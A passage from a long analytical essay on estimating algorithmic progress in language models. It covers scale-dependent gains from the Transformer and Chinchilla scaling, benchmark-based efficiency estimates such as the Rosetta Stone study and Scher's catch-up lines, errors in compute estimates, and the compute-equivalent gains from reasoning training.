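| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A value below 1 means the technique wasted compute. The first two techniques improved with size, as expected from their classification, but neither became useful. The gains that were supposedly independent of size also changed, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The sparse-attention result is hard to interpret, because the larger model with sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have given a gain above 1. The two sizes were close together, and the runs were stopped well before the models had finished improving, so these results are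 weak evidence about what happens at a million times more compute.

One of Sanderson's co-authors gave a stronger summary in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, writing that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues don't quite support this for the Transformer, which was already about six times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP, a tiny budget even in 2017. Its advantage grew with larger budgets, but researchers didn't need large budgets to see that the Transformer was better.

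### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling, which uses smaller models and more training text for the same compute. Under Kaplan's rule, a tenfold increase in compute meant a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In the version of Chinchilla scaling that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same increase means a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text.

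They calculated the saving without training anything. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct, used it to predict the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule, and then worked out how little compute a better-balanced model would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these savings:

| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Saving from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
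| 10^16 | 2.6-fold |
| 10^19 | almost none |
| 10^21 | 1.9-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 | 7.3-fold |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP and diverge above that, so the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests that this is partly why nobody corrected it until 2022. Finding the error also required many expensive training runs. Later work traced Kaplan's rule to experiments on small models, an incomplete count of parameters, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

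These savings are much larger than the 1.25- to 1.6-fold savings that Ho and colleagues published. They are calculated on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach has since written that real developers may have trained older models much less efficiently than the rule implies.

### How much of the total two changes explain

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 in the first version of their paper and a 3,360-fold gain in the revised version. Over 11 years, these totals equal annual factors of 2.2 and 2.1. Both totals are lower than the 22,000-fold estimate, and in the first version they suggested that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into pieces) and many small innovations could explain the difference.

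On a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts the same wherever it comes in the sequence, the switch to Transformers and the correction to Kaplan's rule make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The first version's total for 2025 is 21,400-fold, to which the Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the correction a factor of nearly 10. The Transformer's share on the same scale is therefore about 68 percent.

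Ho and colleagues had put that share at about 20 percent. The somewhat different years covered can't explain the whole difference. Their formula gave the Transformer a constant advantage, so any growth in that advantage had to show up elsewhere, probably as yearly progress. Most of their models used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the fitted curves imply that the Transformer's gain rises from about 60-fold to about 3,000-fold over that range. They had warned that their figure could understate the Transformer's importance if the design also made it easier to use more compute productively.

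A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018, with varied dates and sizes. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. This objection is fair for the Transformers alone. But more than half of the sample was other designs, and the chosen formula used the same exponents for every design, so a difference in slope could still have appeared in the fit as progress over time.

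### What this means for a forecast

A smooth trend in efficiency can come from steady growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year. With the fitted exponents, this growth alone would increase the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 1.7-fold a year. If compute grew only twofold a year, the advantage would grow 1.3-fold a year, and if compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too. A forecaster who extends such a trend therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at the same pace.

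The estimated rate also depends heavily on how many years before 2017 are included, because LSTMs already existed in 2012 and most of the gain came with the Transformer. If compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, the reconstructed gain is 155-fold. Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets an annual factor of 1.58, or a halving time of 18 months. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organization Forethought, spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of 13 months.

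A careful forecaster in 2017 could probably have measured the difference in slope that made the Transformer's advantage grow with scale. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced that year, and the Retro Transformer, which resembles the original design, had nearly the same exponent as the modern one. But a test at a single small size would have shown a six- to eightfold advantage, less than a thousandth of what the fitted curves imply at 10^23 FLOP. To foresee the larger gain, the forecaster would have had to test several sizes, trust a difference in slope that the research of the time gave no reason to expect, and predict how much compute developers would buy.

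The forecast would still have been very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over 11 years, that range is equivalent to 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so a forecaster might have had a useful estimate of the annual rate but only a rough one of the total.

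After 2017, forecasters could largely avoid the problem by starting from the Transformer's own scaling curve, which already shows what the design achieves with more compute. If they also added a yearly efficiency gain measured against LSTMs, they would count the Transformer's improvement over LSTMs twice.

This affects how to judge Cotra's 2020 forecast, which started from the methods of 2020. If the baseline is a Transformer built by Kaplan's rule, the first version's reconstruction for 2025 leaves a gain of nearly 10-fold from correcting that rule and about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, or about 20-fold in five years (1.8-fold a year). With the smaller saving that Ho and colleagues published for the correction, the rate is about 1.3-fold a year, which is what Cotra assumed. Neither rate includes better data or post-training, so they don't show that Cotra was right about efficiency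 as a whole. But they suggest that much of the threefold annual gain used to criticize the forecast was an advantage over designs that developers had already abandoned by 2020.

### Objections to the reconstruction

Ho's main doubt is about extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that ran from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM's curve could bend either way over the five orders of magnitude between 10^18 and 10^23, and nobody is likely to train a plain LSTM with 10^23 FLOP to find out. The fits have an R² of at least 0.98, but a close fit over a narrow range does little to reduce this uncertainty.

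Tuning could also change the result. Gundlach and colleagues used settings from the best LSTMs of 2017 and turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. At one model size, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and comparable work on LSTMs might narrow the gap. Similarly, SGD long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

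The experiments barely cover data and leave out post-training. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data could explain this more easily than scale-dependent gains could. He still accepts that scale dependence is important, and that earlier estimates, including his own, were misleading because they assumed there was none.

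A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many techniques the study had not tested, including several from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The commenter credited one new optimizer, Muon, with about a twofold gain on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques came after the period the team was trying to explain. That answers the criticism of the reconstruction, but it also means the study provides little evidence about progress since 2023.

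Mixture-of-experts designs may be a more serious omission. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the twofold gain in the reconstruction. If they are roughly right, the total is too low and scale-dependent changes account for an even larger share of it.

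### Progress with compute held fixed

To measure how much new ideas contribute, a forecaster needs a rate that does not depend on growing compute. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This again matches Cotra's rate. He multiplies a threefold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5-fold for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a guess of twofold for everything else. His first estimate of the total was three- to fivefold, and he raised it after readers objected.

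Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a 2026 model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total, so they show only that his account is possible.

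In a 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, with the same data and the same eight chips. Every record comes with the training curve and a description of the method. Gundlach had AI models estimate the compute behind each record and found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Faster software contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

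Gundlach estimates the overall rate at 1.61-fold a year, close to the 1.58 from the earlier experiments at 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on spreading the speedrun's gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The competition began only in 2024, from a starting recipe that stands in for GPT-2's. Over the two years of the competition, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year. The longer period makes sense if contestants were mostly applying ideas that researchers had found since 2019, but they also used tricks that work only at this size.

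The two sources also give different estimates for the years they both cover. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the earlier experiments predict 2.85-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach thinks that some speedrun tricks would not work in larger models and that the earlier study probably missed some innovations. Adding a very uncertain allowance for better data and better use of it raises the speedrun estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

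Economic models of AI progress have begun to take these findings into account. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarize Gundlach and colleagues' results as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Their own model multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so a 1 percent gain in either raises capabilities by the same amount. They acknowledge that this equivalence fails if efficiency gains depend on scale, because researchers could then no longer infer the effect of better algorithms from data on the effect of more compute. Their main calculation keeps the simpler assumption and uses the threefold annual rate from Ho and colleagues.

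Forethought argues that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast. If compute stopped growing, progress should be slower than the historical trend, since much of that trend came from larger training runs. But larger budgets may also make new kinds of improvement worthwhile, and nobody can estimate their size from experiments at today's scale. For example, tests of the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP gave little indication of how much it would help at 10^23.

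## How the threefold-a-year trend compares with models since 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated, from models released up to 2023, that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year. They did not offer this as a forecast, but other writers applied it to later years. If the trend had continued from the end of 2023, the compute needed would have fallen ninefold by the end of 2025. Calculations that use newer models give central estimates of 2.7-fold to 57-fold a year, or between 7-fold and about 3,200-fold over the same two years. Most of these estimates are faster than the earlier trend, but they are based on benchmark scores, which depend on every stage of training, whereas Ho and colleagues measured perplexity after pre-training.

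### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The best models often reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, so no single test covers the whole period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can cover both players and puzzles. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

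score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. Because the formula uses only differences, they set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

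A single capability score hides some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires vision. But the fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so the steady rise in scores is not an assumption of the method. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

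### From a capability gain to a compute saving

To separate algorithms from compute, the study assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that value they calculated b for the other models, and found that among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year. The annual saving is therefore

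exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This rate corresponds to a halving time of about 4.6 months. By the same formula, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would have raised capability by only 0.18 units a year at fixed compute.

The result fits the growth in training compute that Crox used, which was four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms and data contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, compute contributed the other 0.25. With k at 0.168, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to contribute that much. Algorithms and data would then account for slightly more than half of the progress at the frontier.

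Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which affects the result in two ways. If k is lower, compute explains less of the rise in capability, so b must have risen faster. Each unit of b then also corresponds to more compute.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

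The researchers could not explain why the estimate from LLaMA 3.1 was so different. They were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range for the annual saving is 1- to 50-fold, which includes the old threefold trend.

Estimating k within families partly answers Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study, because the developer's methods do not vary within a family. But the estimate relies on 12 models from one company and assumes that compute helped every other developer's models equally. It also assumes that k never changes, which rules out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

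### Other calculations from the same data

The study also reports several alternatives, and they disagree by more than their central figures suggest:

| Calculation | Annual saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Main estimate, with distilled models included | 5-fold | about 1 to 20 |
| Trend in the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
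| k from all models, trend in the most efficient | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| k from all models, trend in the most capable | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Lines through models of similar capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The two calculations that estimate k from all models come closest to the old trend, but they have a known bias. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to models of all dates attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. That makes k too high and the rate too low. Adding the release date to the regression is meant to correct this, and it lowers k from 0.22 to about 0.12, which raises the rate to 20-fold. As in the 2024 study, compute and date rise together, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

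As another check, the researchers compared models that used about the same amount of compute and measured how much capability rose with time, which requires no estimate of k. The median gain was 0.4 units a year, somewhat more than the 0.3 in the main calculation, but individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. Converting the median gain into a compute saving does require k, and a k of 0.168 gives a saving of about 11-fold a year.

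### Aaron Scher's catch-up lines

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher bases his estimate on models from 2023 to 2025. For every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he drew a line through the models that reached that score with record-low training compute. He took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database, corrected some of them, and dropped the least certain ones.

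| Minimum score | Models on the line | Annual saving | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50, 55 and 60 | 2 each | 2- to 11-fold | 0 |

The median of these slopes is 16-fold a year. The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale with weights that Scher chose by judgment, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. This average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which covers less than seven months. Without that line, the average falls to about 25-fold. Without the line for a score of 25 as well, it falls to 17-fold, close to the median.

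Grok 3 is the first model on the trend line for a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the results. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look like progress by comparison. The commenter suggested calculating separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57- to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. He added that the lines for 30, 35 and 40, which contain neither model, still give 16- to 26-fold a year. The commenter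 conceded the point, but thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of one or two models and preferred the median.

This reply does not answer every objection. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks or trained them on leaked test questions. Many later models also use much more computation to answer each question, and Scher scored them at their highest effort. He accepts tuning and leaked questions as limitations, but does not think the extra computation matters much for his purpose of judging how soon dangerous capabilities could spread.

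Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, a compute figure that is far too low can set the slope, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the model that starts the line. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on benchmarks. That is a rate of about 40-fold a year. The newer model was trained to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute to run, but the versions without that training were also very close in ability, which suggests that reasoning does not explain all of the saving. However,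 one pair chosen for its efficiency cannot establish a general rate.

Scher and the Rosetta Stone researchers disagree about which evidence to trust. The researchers put their own version of the line method in an appendix because its results varied widely. Scher replies that the most important step in their main estimate, estimating k, uses even less data, with only 12 models. He also objects to excluding distilled models, since developers who are catching up will use existing models to train new ones. He is right if the goal is to measure catch-up, but distillation from a stronger model cannot help the leading developer.

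### A rate that depends on growth in compute

These estimates treat algorithmic progress as a function of time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. They forecast the time horizon, which the research organization METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They argue that time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive from this that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

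A simplified version shows why. Let the time horizon grow at the rate g_H, compute at g_C and algorithmic efficiency at g_A:

g_H = u × g_C + v × g_A

The constants u and v are the benefits of compute and of better algorithms. If growth in compute produces algorithmic progress in a fixed ratio s, so that g_A = s × g_C, then

g_H = (u + v × s) × g_C

On this view, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of efficiency, so a threefold annual gain would become about 1.7-fold. Anyone who forecasts threefold annual gains is therefore also forecasting that compute will keep growing at its past rate, even if the benefit of each algorithm does not depend on scale.

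The assumption is hard to test while compute keeps growing at a similar pace, because a fixed trend and a compute-driven trend give nearly the same predictions. The model also rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, so its forecasts can't count as evidence against one. Its premise of constant growth is also questionable, since in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, METR's time horizon grows about 40 percent faster from October 2024. If compute did not speed up at the same time, the ratio the model treats as fixed had already changed.

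### When the compute figures are too high

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so these studies all rely partly on outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling rule and now chief science officer of Anthropic, had the company's own figures. As Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

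How this affects an estimated rate depends on which models have the wrong figures. Suppose outsiders overstate an older model's compute by a factor m_old and a newer model's by m_new, and the two models are equally capable and T years apart. Then

true annual factor = estimated factor × (m_new / m_old)^(1/T)

If both figures are too high in the same proportion, the errors cancel. Overstating only the newer model hides part of the saving. Overstating only the older one, which may have started the trend line, creates a saving that never happened. For an estimated rate of sixfold a year over two years, a threefold error has these effects:

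| Older model overstated | Newer model overstated | True annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 6 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 6 |
| no | 3-fold | 10.4 |
| 3-fold | no | 3.5 |

Outside estimates of training compute can realistically be off by a factor of three. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the online commenter Vladimir Nesov revised a published guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic used about half as many chips, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. These chips perform about half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the revised total is about a quarter of the old one. One halving comes from the amount of hardware and the other from what counts as one operation, and both are still guesses.

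The same error distorts estimates of how much compute and algorithms each contributed to capability gains. With the Rosetta Stone values of k = 0.168 and a capability gain of 0.55 units a year, fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for 49 percent of the gain. If estimates overstate the newest models' compute threefold over two years, true growth was only about 2.9-fold a year, and compute's share falls to 32 percent.

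*Is there Secret Sauce*, a February 2026 study, attributes the performance of frontier models mainly to compute, which conflicts with Kaplan's conclusion. Exaggerated compute figures for the strongest models would push an outside study toward crediting compute. The two conclusions may also differ partly because they answer different questions. More compute can be the main reason a leading model beats its contemporaries even if better algorithms are the main reason they all beat the previous year's models.

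Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence about Anthropic than about the industry. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their figures. The 10^26 FLOP ceiling also applies to most, but not all, of the 2026 models, and the Rosetta Stone and Scher datasets end in 2025. The disclosure makes it more plausible that the measured rates should be revised upward, but it doesn't show by how much.

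Compute still matters even if the final training run gets smaller. According to 机器之心's summary in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. If a developer uses more compute for experiments and for generating training data, the compute needed for the final run can fall much more than the total needed to reach a capability.

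### Ho's tenfold estimate and the case for better data

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the published estimates in a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI. The uncertainty ranges of those estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This is well above the central results of both studies, but it includes post-training, which he thinks none of the published estimates fully captures.

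His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small 2025 OpenAI model trained with about the same compute, gives an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. That supports a rate of several times a year but is below his best guess.

Because the basic design of language models has changed so little, Ho suggests that most of the gain might come from better data, an argument he takes mainly from the researcher Beren Millidge. But he is not fully convinced that the numbers support this, and he thinks scale-dependent gains are important too. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and rebalance the text and add synthetic material aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement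 learning. Millidge also points to Phi, a series of small Microsoft models that relied heavily on synthetic text.

The spending shows that developers value better data, but it does not measure how much compute that data saves. Distillation and synthetic text offer more direct evidence, because they can give a small model abilities that would otherwise require a much larger training run. Yet the Rosetta Stone estimate was sixfold with known distilled models excluded and fivefold with them included, so distillation does not seem to explain it. Ho cites results like this as a reason for doubt. The test is weak, however, because developers seldom disclose distillation, and the researchers suspected that even some frontier models had learned partly from other models.

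Better data could also explain why progress appears faster on benchmarks than in perplexity. Training on text written to teach mathematics or programming should raise scores in those subjects far more than it improves prediction of Wikipedia articles, the task used for most of the 2024 dataset. If so, efficiency really has improved by different amounts for different uses.

Developers may be improving benchmark scores and little else. The Rosetta Stone researchers looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they do not, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This offers some reassurance about tuning to particular benchmarks, but the comparison would not reveal a gap between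 performance on benchmarks in general and performance on ordinary work.

### Too slow, faster since 2023, or a different measure

Compared with the sixfold estimate, the threefold trend was too slow by one halving a year, an error nearly as large as Cotra's against the threefold rate. It predicted a 9-fold saving over two years, while the newer rate gives 36-fold. The trend was too slow by 1.7 halvings a year against Ho's tenfold guess and by 2.4 against Scher's median.

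None of this shows that Ho and colleagues mismeasured the rate up to 2023. The range around the sixfold estimate includes three, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a rate slower than threefold. The newer figures also cover different work. An eightfold saving on benchmark tasks could combine a threefold saving in pre-training with a 2.7-fold saving from post-training, which would leave the old trend unchanged.

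Separate evidence suggests that progress sped up. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted a trend to the best models that could change slope once, and the change came in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. If compute contributed 0.25 units a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, the part left for algorithms and data rose from 0.10 to 0.44 units a year. That converts to annual compute savings of 1.8-fold before the change and about 14-fold after. On these assumptions, a steady threefold rate overstates progress in 2023 and greatly understates it in 2025.

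The break is uncertain. It fell just short of the researchers' threshold of a twofold change, and their method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data that had none. It also came several months before the rise of models trained to reason before answering, though other measures, including METR's time horizon, sped up closer to when those models arrived. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, only an index built from WeirdML V2 is best fit by a single straight line. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

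That exception suggests that the speed-up came from new kinds of training and was strongest on the tasks they targeted. GPT-5 is the clearest example. According to Epoch AI's estimates, reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, although continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have required about 10^27 FLOP. It was still 0.56 units more capable than GPT-4.5. At k = 0.168, matching that gain through compute alone would have taken a training run 28 times as large. OpenAI released the two models a little over five months apart, and no plausible rate of pre-training progress would produce such a gain in that time.

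The threefold-a-year trend therefore failed mainly at predicting benchmark performance, which nobody had fitted it to do. Post-training and better-targeted data probably account for most of the gains it missed, and their contribution seems to have grown quickly from 2024. It is still unclear whether pre-training efficiency also began to improve faster, because the newer studies do not measure it separately.

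The old threefold rate was still in use in 2026. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective used it to grade Cotra's forecast, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues used it in the main calculation of their economic model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a range of two- to sixfold, which covers both the old trend and the main Rosetta Stone estimate but not Ho's best guess. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold with the old rate, 30-fold with the Rosetta Stone rate and 50-fold with Ho's. There is no clear reason to abandon the threefold figure when modelling pre-training alone, but forecasts of what finished AI systems can do need a higher one.

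## Gains from reasoning training, which earlier trends left out

Ho and colleagues measured the threefold annual gain with tests of text prediction, so it could not include an improvement that leaves text prediction unchanged. OpenAI introduced such an improvement in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

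### How reasoning training works

A developer starts with a pre-trained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its steps (a "chain of thought") before giving a final answer. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Attempts in which the model splits a problem into parts, checks a result or drops a bad approach succeed more often, so the model learns to do these things more, and its responses get longer.

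On long problems, a small gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time solves the whole problem 35 percent of the time. If checking its work raises the rate to 99 percent per step, it solves the problem 90 percent of the time.

Pre-training loss can stay the same throughout reasoning training. Developers measure it by having the model predict existing text without reasoning first, and Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki likewise writes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

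### How much compute the gain was worth

Large gains from post-training were visible before o1. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that post-training improvements each raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. At threefold a year, that equals one and a half to three years of progress. Pachocki writes that GPT-4, released the same year, could already use a chain of thought productively, which motivated OpenAI to train for it. A forecaster in 2023 therefore had reason to think that a pre-training trend would leave out large gains, but little basis for predicting when they would arrive or how many tasks they would help with.

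In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain from reasoning training. They collected benchmark scores and training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts score from compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it was about nine times what GPT-4o used.

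Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1- to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10. The OpenAI results were broadly similar. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were based on.

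They concluded that the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7- to 10-fold gain for the Transformer, but not with the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, which imply a Transformer gain in the thousands at 10^23 FLOP. Any ranking of the two gains is also uncertain because the Transformer estimates are based on compute at equal loss, while the reasoning estimate is based on compute at equal benchmark scores.

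The tenfold figure could be too low, because fitting a curve to successive GPT models attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. Leaked test questions could also make the figure too high.

The gain also varies by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on one mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About 10 percent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with creative writing, which is hard to grade automatically, or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points, but benchmarks tend to consist of checkable questions, which suit reasoning training best.

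Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that reinforcement learning on checkable problems cannot really be measured as efficiency. His objection is strongest for the largest gains. A compute-equivalent gain is meaningful only if enough extra pre-training would have produced the same score, and Ho and Berg concede that there may not be enough text for the training runs needed to match very large gains. The measure is more meaningful for gains of around tenfold, because a developer could realistically choose between a larger pre-training run and reasoning training.

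### Computation at the time of answering

Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more computation on each question, and a measure based on training compute doesn't count that computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off, and switching it on multiplies the output by a further 10 to 20. Each answer can therefore take 20 to 60 times as much text as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

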